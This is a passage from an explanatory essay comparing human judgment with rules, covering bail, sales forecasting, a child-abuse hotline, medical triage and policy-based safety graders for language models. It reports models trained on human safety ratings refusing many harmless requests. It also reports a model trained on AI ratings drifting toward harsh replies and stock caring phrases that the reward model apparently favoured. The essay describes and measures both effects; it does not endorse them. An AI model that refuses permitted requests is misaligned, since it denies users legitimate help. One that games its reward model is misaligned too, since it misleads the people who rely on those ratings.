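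Officers' decisions to loosen supervision are easier to defend as good use of discretion. They relaxed supervision for 941 people without a detectable rise in arrests, which would free up time for other parolees. This could be because the officers chose well or because supervision matters little for people near a boundary.

### Why the size of an adjustment matters

Bail judges must say yes or no, but a manager who disagrees with a sales forecast can change it a little or a lot. The change reduces the error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the error. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 1,000 units and the company goes on to sell 1,100. Raising the forecast to 1,150 cuts the error from 100 units to 50, but raising it to 1,250 increases the error to 150.

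Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in which managers could adjust the output of a statistical model. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help the most. Small ones often did harm, although by the arithmetic above they should be safer because they are less likely to overshoot. Managers were also much less successful when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it.

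Later evidence is similar. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reviews a case study of a British pharmaceutical company in which large downward adjustments improved the forecasts. Upward adjustments, especially small ones, reduced accuracy on average. In an older series of studies at a British healthcare company, managers were good at spotting wrong statistical forecasts, and their large adjustments helped more often than their small ones. The managers were too optimistic but still improved accuracy overall.

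The most likely explanation is that managers need a reason to make a large change. Someone who cuts a forecast by half has probably heard that a factory has closed or a big customer has left, which is the business equivalent of a broken leg. Someone who adds 3% may only have a feeling about the product, or may see a pattern in random ups and downs. Feddersen notes that managers also adjust forecasts for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as showing that they have reviewed them or pleasing colleagues who want a smoother-looking line. The preference for raising forecasts looks like ordinary optimism about sales.

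The size of a manager's adjustment is a useful clue to how good the reason behind it was. That doesn't mean managers should make their small adjustments larger, because size would stop being a useful clue if they began inflating their changes to look confident.

### When the rule itself breaks

The strongest evidence for human discretion comes from a computer fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child-abuse hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. The score summarized hundreds of items in the county's records and helped staff decide whether to send an investigator. At the highest levels of risk, the system labeled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn the call away.

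The county later discovered that the software had been reading certain records as zero when they weren't. This made many scores slightly wrong and some badly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and checked how the staff had responded to the faulty ones.

Workers investigated 66% of all calls that the system labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labeled mandatory by mistake. They were even better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the others. When the true score was high enough to make an investigation mandatory, workers were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the score on the screen.

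The investigations suggest these were good decisions. After visiting the family, a social worker decides whether to open a case. Among investigations with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case in more than half of those where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff could still listen to the caller and look up the original records, which were correct. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. A newer employee who had always worked with the score might not have known what to look for.

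The workers needn't have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores, though. A worker who ignored the score and judged each call from the conversation and the records would also have agreed more with the true score than with the faulty one, because the true score was based on the same records. The workers did pay some attention to the score, since their decisions followed it more closely after it was introduced. But they may have resisted its errors mainly because they kept making up their own minds.

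That independence can do harm when the score is working. The workers turned away about a third of calls labeled mandatory, and most of those labels were presumably correct. Some of these refusals may have been right, because a caller can reveal things that no database contains, and the county wanted staff to consider more than the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that human judgment can protect against a broken rule, but they didn't test whether the staff made better decisions overall than a correctly working score would have made. Whether the protection justifies the mistaken overrides depends on how often the rule breaks and how badly.

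### What separates good overrides from bad

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that, on average, people working with an AI system did better than people working alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. It typically fell short on tasks that required a decision, and had better results on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

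This fits what happened in the bail court, where the typical judge was worse than the algorithm at predicting misconduct and also poor at recognizing the algorithm's mistakes, which requires much the same knowledge. Because rating an answer is a decision task, the finding also means that a developer shouldn't expect safety raters to improve a grader's scores on requests where the grader is already more accurate than they are. But this is an average, and the stronger bail judges did improve on an algorithm that beat most of their colleagues.

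Good overrides usually rest on a fact that the rule doesn't include. A manager who raises a December forecast because of Christmas makes it worse if the model already accounts for Christmas. Feddersen calls this double counting. A safety rater can make the same mistake by lowering a grader's score because instructions for igniting fireworks seem dangerously exact, when the grader's policy already penalizes that exactness.

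But a fact the rule lacks is useful only if it helps predict the outcome. The weaker bail judges used many facts that the algorithm lacked, such as an out-of-state address, and made worse decisions as a result. Hearing about another defendant's violent crime also gave them new information, but it wasn't about the defendant they were judging. A safety rater who has just read a horrifying answer may similarly become harsher on the next few, even if they are harmless.

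People are also more likely to be right to override a rule when they can see that its inputs are wrong. The hotline staff could see a family history that the software had read as zero, so they didn't need a better theory of child abuse to override the county's model correctly. Similarly, if a grader had received only the last message of a long conversation, a safety rater who had read the earlier messages, where the user explained whom they planned to hurt, would have an excellent reason to override its score.

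Showing people how a rule works might help them avoid double counting. Feddersen tested this with online participants who could adjust forecasts of real Walmart sales. Those who saw the forecast broken down into parts, such as the long-term trend, the weekly cycle and the effect of special events, made fewer harmful adjustments than those who saw only the total. But when participants could adjust each part separately, their adjustments did the most harm. Participants were happiest with the version that gave no explanation.

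## How can one tell whose overrides to trust, and on which cases?

An expert who is less accurate than a rule may still know things that the rule leaves out, and so may be worth consulting about some cases. One can test for such knowledge by checking whether the expert can tell apart cases that the rule can't distinguish. Comparing the average accuracy of the expert and the rule can't reveal it.

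### Two physicians with the same accuracy

Suppose a risk score divides 1,000 patients into two groups of 500. In the high-risk group 400 patients are seriously ill, and in the low-risk group 100 are. A hospital that admits the high-risk group and sends everyone else home makes the right decision for 800 patients.

Two physicians, Adams and Baker, each judge only 700 patients correctly. Baker follows the score but carelessly does the opposite for a random sixth of the patients. Adams ignores the score and, in both groups, admits 90% of the seriously ill patients and 50% of the others.

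| Group | Adams's decision | Patients | Seriously ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Admit | 410 | 88% |
| High risk | Send home | 90 | 44% |
| Low risk | Admit | 290 | 31% |
| Low risk | Send home | 210 | 5% |

Within each group, the patients Baker admits are no sicker than those Baker sends home, so Baker's opinion adds nothing to the score. Adams's opinion adds information in both groups. If the hospital follows the score but also sends home the 90 high-risk patients whom Adams would send home, it will be right about 50 of them and wrong about 40. It then makes the right decision for 810 patients, even though Adams alone is ten percentage points less accurate than the score.

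*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general example. An outcome is the sum of two variables, X and U, plus noise. An algorithm has only X but uses its exact value, while the expert has both but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The expert can predict much worse than the algorithm and still supply information about U that no algorithm could get from X. In practice nobody has recorded U, so a test for this kind of knowledge has to work without it.

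### Swapping decisions between identical records

Alur and colleagues tried such a test on emergency-room physicians, who must decide whether to hospitalize patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score rates these patients' risk from 0 to 23, using nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and liver disease. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a physician can ask about them.

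The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. The researchers counted a patient as needing hospitalization if the patient required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up patients who have the same values for all nine facts.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the physicians' two decisions but leave the outcomes where they are.
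3. Count the errors in the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffling 1,000 times.
4. Compare these counts with the number of errors the physicians really made. If they knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, their real decisions should do no better than a typical shuffle.

In one run with 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the two patients' decisions didn't change the number of errors in 956 pairs, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In each of the other 44 pairs, the physicians had hospitalized one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed the hospital. The physicians had hospitalized the right patient in 42 of those pairs. Randomly shuffling the decisions within pairs almost never does as well, so this is very strong evidence that the physicians used information beyond the nine facts.

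The test also separates knowledge from caution. A physician who hospitalizes everybody would hospitalize both patients in every pair, so swapping the decisions would change nothing.

Most of the physicians' apparent inferiority in overall accuracy came from their caution. They hospitalized 86% of patients when about 42% needed it, and were right 55% of the time. Hospitalizing only patients who scored above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have missed 27% of the patients who needed the hospital, while the physicians missed about 1%. With a cutoff that missed equally few patients, the score was right 53% of the time.

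The result doesn't rule out a better algorithm, such as one that also had each patient's list of medications. It also doesn't identify which physicians had the knowledge, because the test pooled them all. A run with 250 pairs gave a clear result, so a hospital could test a single physician who had seen several hundred such patients, provided enough of them had identical records. The bail study could identify a group of stronger judges partly because it had about 600 cases per judge.

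### Groups that look the same to an algorithm

Few patients have an exact match. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine facts and got 669 groups, most with only a few patients. Groups this small are enough to show that physicians add information on average, but not which patients a physician should see.

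Sorting patients by their total score gives much larger groups. The physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes at most score levels, including those just above and below a cutoff of 2. But patients with the same score can differ in pulse or blood pressure, so a better algorithm might have separated them without a physician.

The researchers therefore define groups that no algorithm within reach could split usefully. Let *F* be the set of predictors that the hospital could realistically use, X a patient's recorded facts and Y the outcome. A set of patients *S* is α-indistinguishable if, for every predictor *f* in *F*,

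|Cov(*f*(X), Y | X ∈ *S*)| ≤ α

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. By this definition, every available predictor has almost no linear relation to the outcome inside the set. In the invented example, the score treats all members of a group alike, so its covariance with illness inside the group is exactly zero. Baker's decisions also have zero covariance with illness, while Adams's have a covariance of 0.064 in each group.

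Alur and colleagues prove that if the hospital adjusts its prediction inside the set according to the expert's verdict, its mean squared error will be lower than that of any predictor in *F* by at least 4 × Cov² − 2α. For Adams, 4 × Cov² is 4 × 0.064², or about 0.016. In the low-risk group, the error actually falls from 0.160, when the hospital gives everyone a 20% risk, to 0.143, when it uses 31% for patients Adams would admit and 5% for the rest.

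For the bleeding patients, *F* contained every decision tree with at most three successive splits on the nine facts and the score. The researchers refined a risk prediction until no such tree could improve it much within any band of predicted risk, which produced seven groups. They then checked the physicians' decisions on 724 patients they had set aside. The decisions still helped predict outcomes within the groups, most of all in the fourth. Overall, using the decisions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

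Seven groups are few enough for the hospital to set a rule for each one. It can hospitalize everyone in the group, send everyone home, or ask the physician, which makes 3⁷, or 2,187, possible policies. Under a very cautious policy, it would hospitalize all patients with a predicted risk of at least 90% and ask the physician about everyone else. The physicians had hospitalized all of those high-risk patients, so under this policy physicians would make 7.6% fewer decisions and no outcomes would change.

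A bolder policy leaves only the fourth group to the physician and automates the other 86% of decisions. It hospitalized 97.4% of the patients who needed hospital care and 53.6% of those who didn't, while the physicians hospitalized 99.7% and 77.0%. If 42% of patients need hospital care, the bolder policy would miss about ten more of them per 1,000 patients but avoid about 136 needless hospitalizations. It is better only if a miss is less than about 14 times as bad as a needless stay. Guidelines call for catching at least 99% of the patients at risk, and Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use. They also selected and evaluated the attractive policies on the same 724 patients, so part of the advantage may be luck.

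### When information doesn't change the decision

Knowing something the rule misses doesn't always justify overriding it. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared how well three radiologists and eight algorithms detected collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. Neither group was clearly better overall. But all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung in 148 of the patients, and the radiologists correctly cleared some of them. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 actually had a collapsed lung and 42 didn't.

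| Radiologist | Patients rightly cleared | Patients wrongly cleared | Override precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| 2 | 20 | 29 | 41% |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 53% |

Someone who cleared patients at random would be right 28% of the time, so all three radiologists had useful information. Yet at best their overrides were right about as often as they were wrong, so they would do harm overall if missing a collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm. The radiologists look better in the paper because it measures accuracy with a correlation, which is zero for any method that gives everyone the same answer. The standard for a correct answer may also have favored them, since it was a majority vote of five other radiologists.

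Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that a person's information is worth having only if it could change what the organization does. They define the value of consulting someone about a case as the average, over everything the person might report, of

(payoff of the best action given the report) − (payoff of the rule's original action given the report)

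If the rule's action remains best whatever the person reports, the value is zero, however much the report would improve a forecast.

Which patients the hospital should ask Adams about depends on how bad each kind of error is. If both errors are equally bad, the hospital should admit anyone whose risk is above 50%. Adams's opinion then matters only in the high-risk group, where it can lower a patient's estimated risk from 80% to 44%. Now suppose that missing a seriously ill patient is nine times as bad as a needless admission. The cutoff falls to 10%, and the hospital would admit everyone if it used the score alone. Adams's opinion no longer affects admissions in the high-risk group, but in the low-risk group it identifies 210 patients whose risk is only 5% and who can be sent home.

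Shah and colleagues tested their measure on chest X-rays read by five radiologists. When false alarms and misses counted equally, sending a radiologist the 10% of images that the measure ranked highest raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Sending the images closest to the model's cutoff raised it by 7.4 points. Sending those where the radiologist should add the most predictive information raised it by only 4.6, barely more than the 3.9 from a random choice. The gains were this large because the model was weak. When false alarms were five times as bad as misses, about 97% of the strongest disagreements between radiologist and model would not have changed the decision. When the two errors were weighted unequally, the much simpler method of picking the cases closest to the cutoff worked about as well as the new measure.

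Where a criterion exists, an organization can also count how many of people's overrides were correct. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of the earlier break-even result. If the rule is more accurate than the person, and the final decision is always their shared answer when they agree, the combination is more accurate than either exactly when override precision is above 50%. The paper also covers seven clinical experiments in which doctors gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer, and then made a final decision. The last column below uses the paper's counts and treats a case as an override if the doctor kept a first answer that differed from the AI's.

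| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors after seeing AI | Override precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of bowel bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

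The doctors ended up more accurate than the AI only in the three experiments where they had started out more accurate. In the other four, doctors who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer at least 84% of the time, but they lost more by also keeping many wrong answers. These counts point to a different problem from the one Campagner and colleagues suggest, which is that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Five of the seven experiments used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a real system's.

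### Ways to combine a person with a rule

If an organization has records of both verdicts and outcomes, it can add the person's verdict to the formula as one more input. The formula will then weight the verdict by how much it has improved predictions in the past, which may be not at all. This works only if the person keeps judging in the same way and the verdict doesn't merely repeat the formula's answer. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, describe a recommendation from research on predicting how long surgery will take, which is to enter only the adjustment that the person would make because of private information. A drawback is that the formula gives the person's verdict the same weight whether it is based on a broken leg or a hunch.

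Averaging needs no records of past verdicts. Blattberg and Hoch recommended it in their 1990 paper *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, which studied five business forecasting situations. In all five, combining the model with the manager predicted outcomes better than either alone. On average, the combination explained 0.09 more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, an improvement of 16%.

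Averaging helps because errors partly cancel. Suppose a model's forecasts are typically off by 100 units and a manager's by 120, with no bias on either side. If their errors are unrelated, the average is typically off by

√(100² + 120²) / 2 ≈ 78

If the errors have a correlation of .5, the average is typically off by about 95, which is hardly better than the model. If the manager is typically off by 180, the average is slightly worse than the model alone, even when their errors are unrelated. So averaging helps only if the manager is nearly as accurate as the model and makes different mistakes. It also handles broken legs badly, because a manager who knows that a factory has burned down can move the forecast only halfway to the manager's own estimate.

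Sending selected cases to a person lets them act fully on what they know, but someone has to identify the right cases in advance. The right number of cases to send also depends on the person. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025), participants of middling ability did best when they split the decisions fairly evenly with an algorithm.

Whether to trust someone's overrides also depends on their goals. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, considers a social worker who knows things the algorithm doesn't but dislikes investigating. Suppose the county wants to investigate any family whose risk is above 20%, the worker investigates only above 40%, and the algorithm puts a family at 30%. If the worker's knowledge would change that figure to either 10% or 60%, the worker will do what the county wants. If it would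 change it only to 15% or 35%, the worker will investigate in neither case, and the county should investigate without leaving the decision to the worker. Xu concludes that requiring a human to make every decision can produce worse decisions than having no human involved.

An organization can also let people override the rule only within limits. Chen and colleagues analyze a gas station manager who follows the software's recommended price but never charges more than $5.00 a gallon, because a nearby station charges $4.80. They show that a cap based on fixed beliefs usually adds nothing if the algorithm keeps getting closer to the best answer as its data grow. A cap can help when the algorithm lacks important knowledge such as competitors' prices, assumes the wrong kind of relationship between variables, or learns from corrupted data, as with the faulty child-abuse scores in Allegheny County.

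Restricting overrides to a list of reasons would require people to name the fact the rule missed. A developer could let safety raters override a grader only if they identify something in the conversation that the policy doesn't cover, and count how often each type of reason proves correct. The list would still need an "other" category for exceptions nobody anticipated, and the developer would learn only slowly whether to trust overrides in that category, because there would be few cases of each kind.

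### Choosing what to show the person

All these methods take the person's judgment as given, but a rule could also help the person judge better. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, propose that an algorithm pick out a few facts about each case instead of recommending a verdict. The person can then combine those facts with information the algorithm doesn't have, which is hard to do with only a score.

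One study simulated a person estimating the price and other features of 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. On a scale where showing nothing gives an error of 1, showing the same ten facts about every home reduced the error to 0.39. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home reduced it to 0.16. Showing all 43 available facts gave 0.24, so extra information sometimes misled the simulated person. These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the algorithm had access to each home's true price when choosing which facts to show. A grader that picks out passages for a safety rater has to do so without access to the true answer about whether the response is harmful.

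Readers also differ in whether they consider why the algorithm chose those facts. Guo and Spiess prove that, for a reader who fully accounts for the algorithm's choice, private information can only reduce the expected error. A designer who doesn't know what private information such readers have can therefore plan for a reader who has none. The guarantee fails for readers who take the facts at face value. For instance, a rater who sees only the three most alarming sentences of a long conversation may assume that the rest is just as bad.

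## How do policy-based safety graders compare with human raters?

The most detailed comparison comes from OpenAI, which in 2024 trained one language model on human safety ratings and another on a formula that scored responses against a written policy. The model trained on human ratings gave slightly fewer unsafe answers but refused about five times as many harmless requests. However, those raters followed the same policy as the formula, so we learn little from the experiment about raters who give an overall impression. Most later studies have only measured how often a grader agrees with people, which is typically 80% to 93% of the time.

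### Asking raters about one rule at a time

A developer who finds human ratings too inconsistent can keep the raters and ask them narrower questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) did this in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Each rater saw one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model that estimates the probability that the chatbot broke a given rule in a given conversation.

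They also tested whether narrow questions work better than a broad one. People held 1,078 conversations with a less trained version of the chatbot. In about half they tried to make it break a particular rule, and in the rest they tried to make it say anything harmful. Two raters then judged whether each conversation broke each specific rule about harm, and whether it broke a general rule against any statement that could be considered harmful.

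The raters' agreement on the general rule was 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.53 when their verdicts on the specific rules were combined into a single verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any of them. The conversations were the same, so the narrower questions probably explain the difference.

Rule-by-rule verdicts were also easier for a model to learn from. The researchers trained two models on 538 of the conversations, one to consider each rule separately and the other to decide in one step whether a conversation was safe. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, the rule-by-rule model would pick out the violation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the one-step model. With half the training data, the rule-by-rule model still scored 81%. The researchers also built the two models somewhat differently, which may explain part of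 the gap. Still, the result is what one would expect from Einhorn's study, in which a formula made better use of pathologists' separate observations than the pathologists did.

To train Sparrow, the researchers averaged the scores for all the rules, put the average on the same scale as a score for how much people liked the response, and added the two. This gave every rule equal weight, as in the simple formulas that Dawes recommended. People who tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

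The general rule's one advantage was that raters could use it to report harms that none of the specific rules covered. Among 566 conversations in which people looked for any kind of harm, at least 19 (3.4%) contained such a harm, all involving misinformation or the release of sensitive information. Glaese and colleagues hadn't tried to write a complete set of rules, and a fuller policy might have covered most of the 19.

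### A language model as the rater

Three months after the Sparrow paper, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human harmlessness ratings in training with judgments by a language model using 16 short principles. The model being trained first criticized and rewrote its own harmful answers in light of the principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. It then produced two responses to each of about 183,000 provocative requests. For each pair, a language model judged which response better fitted a principle picked at random. Under one principle, it had to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The researchers trained the reward model on these preferences and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

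Crowdworkers judged the new assistant to be less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness ratings. But the human and AI raters had been working toward different goals, so the result doesn't clearly favor the AI rater. The human ratings dated from Anthropic's earlier project, when Bai and colleagues asked workers to pick the more harmful response. Those workers had probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", which are harmless. For the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The assistant trained on human ratings was therefore penalized for a habit that the old instructions had encouraged. If the original workers had received the new instructions, their ratings might also have produced a better assistant.

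Constitutional AI is also less like a fixed formula than its name suggests. Mu and colleagues object that a guideline such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the model to decide what counts as harm, much as the crowdworkers did. Consistent with this objection, Anthropic found that varying the number of principles the model used for its rewrites hardly changed how harmless they were. The model may have been relying mostly on a general idea of harm that it had already learned.

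Too much training on these AI ratings also made the assistant harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or led it to end its replies with stock phrases telling users they were valued and cared for. Presumably the reward model had given such phrases high scores.

### How Rule Based Rewards turns a policy into a score

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, developed by Mu and colleagues, gives the language model less freedom. The policy first sorts requests into three kinds. Requests for criminal advice should get a brief refusal, requests for methods of self-harm should get a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's feelings, and harmless requests should get an answer.

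The grader then judges each yes-or-no statement for that kind of request. It can answer only "yes" or "no", and the formula uses the probability it gives to "yes" as a feature. The researchers also multiply the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely the response is to belong to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. Including these five estimates, the formula is a weighted sum of 18 to 23 features, depending on the kind of request.

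An invented example for a request to write malware has only three features, weighted −4 for disallowed content, +1 for a short apology and −1.5 for judgmental language.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Disallowed content | Short apology | Judgmental | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, polite refusal | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Scolding refusal | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
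| Working malware | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.8 |

The malware has the highest helpfulness score, but the weighted features move it to last place.

To find suitable weights, the researchers needed sets of responses whose correct order they already knew. They got them by having a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 requests. For a request that deserved a refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a scolding tone, and one response with the forbidden content. The computer then adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs of a better and a worse response:

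loss = max(0, 1 + score of the worse response − score of the better one)

The loss is zero if the better response leads by at least one point. In the table, the polite refusal leads the scolding one by 1.4 points, so that pair needs no correction. If it led by only 0.3, the loss would be 0.7 and the computer would change the weights. With so few weights, the calculation takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

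Like the 1941 schizophrenia scale, the result is a formula that turns impressions into a total by a fixed rule, but it isn't actuarial. Burgess could have found from his parole records that one of his factors had nothing to do with reoffending, whereas Mu and colleagues' method can't reveal that a short apology does users no good, because the policy requires an apology in a firm refusal and the computer fits the weights to the policy. The formula therefore resembles Goldberg's models of his judges, with the policy in place of the judge. It will apply the policy, including any mistakes in it, more consistently than a person would.

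### Human ratings against the rules

To compare the formula with human ratings, Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a large model. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from people's ratings of responses to safety-related requests. The third used the formula and the machine-written examples. Researchers on the team then judged one response from each version to every test request, without knowing which version had written it.

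| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues summarize each row with an F1 score, a kind of average that is low if either percentage is low. The version trained with the rules scores 97.1, and the one trained on human ratings scores 91.7. But F1 gives both kinds of failure equal weight, and the version with no safety training scores 95.8, which also beats the one trained on human ratings. Few developers would consider that a reason to choose the version without safety training.

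The test included 283 harmless requests and 70 that deserved a firm refusal, so training on the rules instead of human ratings prevented about 35 needless refusals and led to nine or ten more unsafe answers. For this set of requests, the human ratings produced the better model if an unsafe answer is more than about three and a half times as bad as a needless refusal. Real users send a different mix of requests, so the break-even point would be different in practice.

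The test used 198 requests from XSTest, a public collection of harmless questions that sound alarming, and real conversations that an automatic filter had flagged as unsafe. In a separate automated check on XSTest, the model trained on human ratings refused only 4.5% of the requests, so most of its needless refusals in the main test probably came from the real conversations. It refused some very innocent questions, including one about how to steal a base in baseball.

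The same pattern appeared on 790 real requests that the filter had marked as unsafe. By the researchers' automated measure, 99.8% of responses were safe after training on human ratings and 96.0% after training on the rules. Human ratings made the model more cautious. As with the tests for lung clots, the question is whether the ratings also made it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

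A side experiment with a smaller model comes close to answering this. The researchers set the weights by hand instead of fitting them, giving the five classes values from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for a disallowed one and multiplying them all by ten. The larger weights made safety count for more against helpfulness, and the model became about as safe as the one trained on human ratings (98.6% compared with 99.3%). But it refused about 12% of harmless requests, compared with about 25% for the other model. So the rules seem to have made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and not just more lenient. The automated scoring relied on the same yes-or-no statements as the training, however, which weakens the evidence.

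Hand-set weights did almost as well overall as fitted ones, with F1 scores of about 93 and 94 respectively, which is consistent with the research on equal weights.

Developers can combine the two methods. When Mu and colleagues added the formula to a reward model trained on human ratings, again with a smaller model, over-refusals fell by 16 percentage points, while safety fell only from 99.3% to 96.2%.

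### How much of this was the raters' fault?

The human raters in this experiment knew OpenAI's policies well and had been labeling similar requests under similar instructions for several months. They scored four responses to each request from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines, which gave a perfect refusal a 7, a long-winded refusal a lower score, and any response with forbidden content a 1. Both sides of the comparison therefore applied the same policy, and the human raters weren't judging harmlessness holistically.

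The worst failure on the human side came mostly from the mix of training examples, and each individual rating may have been correct. The first model that the researchers trained on the human ratings refused every harmless request in their test. Only a third of the harmless requests in the training data came with an example of a bad refusal. Overall, the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, so the reward model scored refusing a harmless question almost as high as answering it helpfully.

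The researchers fixed the problem by replacing one of the imperfect answers to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50. All the human-rating results above use this corrected data. The formula avoids the problem because it scores each new response directly during training, so it lowers the model's reward for refusing a harmless request even if no one supplied a similar example beforehand.

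For the human-ratings version, people also decided which training requests deserved an answer, while an automatic system decided this for the rules version. People agreed with about 85% of the system's "harmless" labels. Some of the difference between the trained models could therefore come from this earlier classification step.

The test probably favored the rules. Researchers who knew the policy thoroughly decided which response each test request deserved. Researchers also labeled the 518 responses they used to refine the grader's instructions. If the raters understood an ambiguous passage differently from the people who wrote the policy, the writers' reading would count as correct. Mu and colleagues hid the models' names from the evaluators, which prevents deliberate favoritism but not this problem.

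The raters who favored the US suicide hotline are a better example of what happens when people have too little guidance. The written rules instead favor replies that leave out such resources and encourage users in general terms to seek professional help. This is better for a user in another country, but a user in the United States loses a number that could have helped. A rater who knew where the user lived could have improved on both the rules and the choices of the raters who missed the problem.

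### A weak grader makes a strict one

Rule Based Rewards also depends on how well the grader answers the yes-or-no questions. Mu and colleagues compared four graders. The largest was about the size of GPT-4, and the others took roughly 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% as much computing power to train. The last two columns of the table show how often a flawed response got a higher total score than the ideal one.

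| Grader | Questions answered correctly | Ranking errors, harmless requests | Ranking errors, requests to refuse firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 44% | 32.7% | 5.2% |
| Small | 68% | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 75% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Large | 94% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The smallest grader did worse than a coin toss on the questions, yet the formula based on its answers ranked refusals correctly about 95% of the time. This can happen because a grader that usually says "yes" when the answer is "no" still provides information, which the fitting procedure can use by reversing the sign of the weight. Random answers provide no information for the procedure to use.

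The researchers trained models with graders of different sizes. The models were about equally safe, but those trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests. A developer who tested only for unsafe answers might therefore conclude that a small grader was good enough.

Even the largest grader was much less accurate on some questions than on others. It was right 99.6% of the time about whether a response used threatening language, but only 83% of the time about whether a response fully answered the request. The second question requires knowing what a complete answer would contain, so it is closer to the kind of judgment the formula was supposed to replace.

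### Graders and human labels in 2025 and 2026

Newer graders can apply a policy they were not trained on. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that take any written policy and the text to be judged, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that used several policies at once. The larger model matched the reference labels for every policy on 46.3% of items, slightly more than the 43.2% for GPT-5, the company's general-purpose model.

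That score counted an item as a failure if any verdict was wrong, so it could be low even for a grader that was usually right on each policy. For example, if there were five policies and the errors were independent, a grader that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right on only 47% of the items.

OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models. Labeled examples evidently convey something the policy text leaves out, perhaps knowledge of exceptions or just a clearer idea of where a vague phrase such as "graphic violence" begins to apply. A trained classifier may therefore still be more accurate for a developer with a stable policy and many labels.

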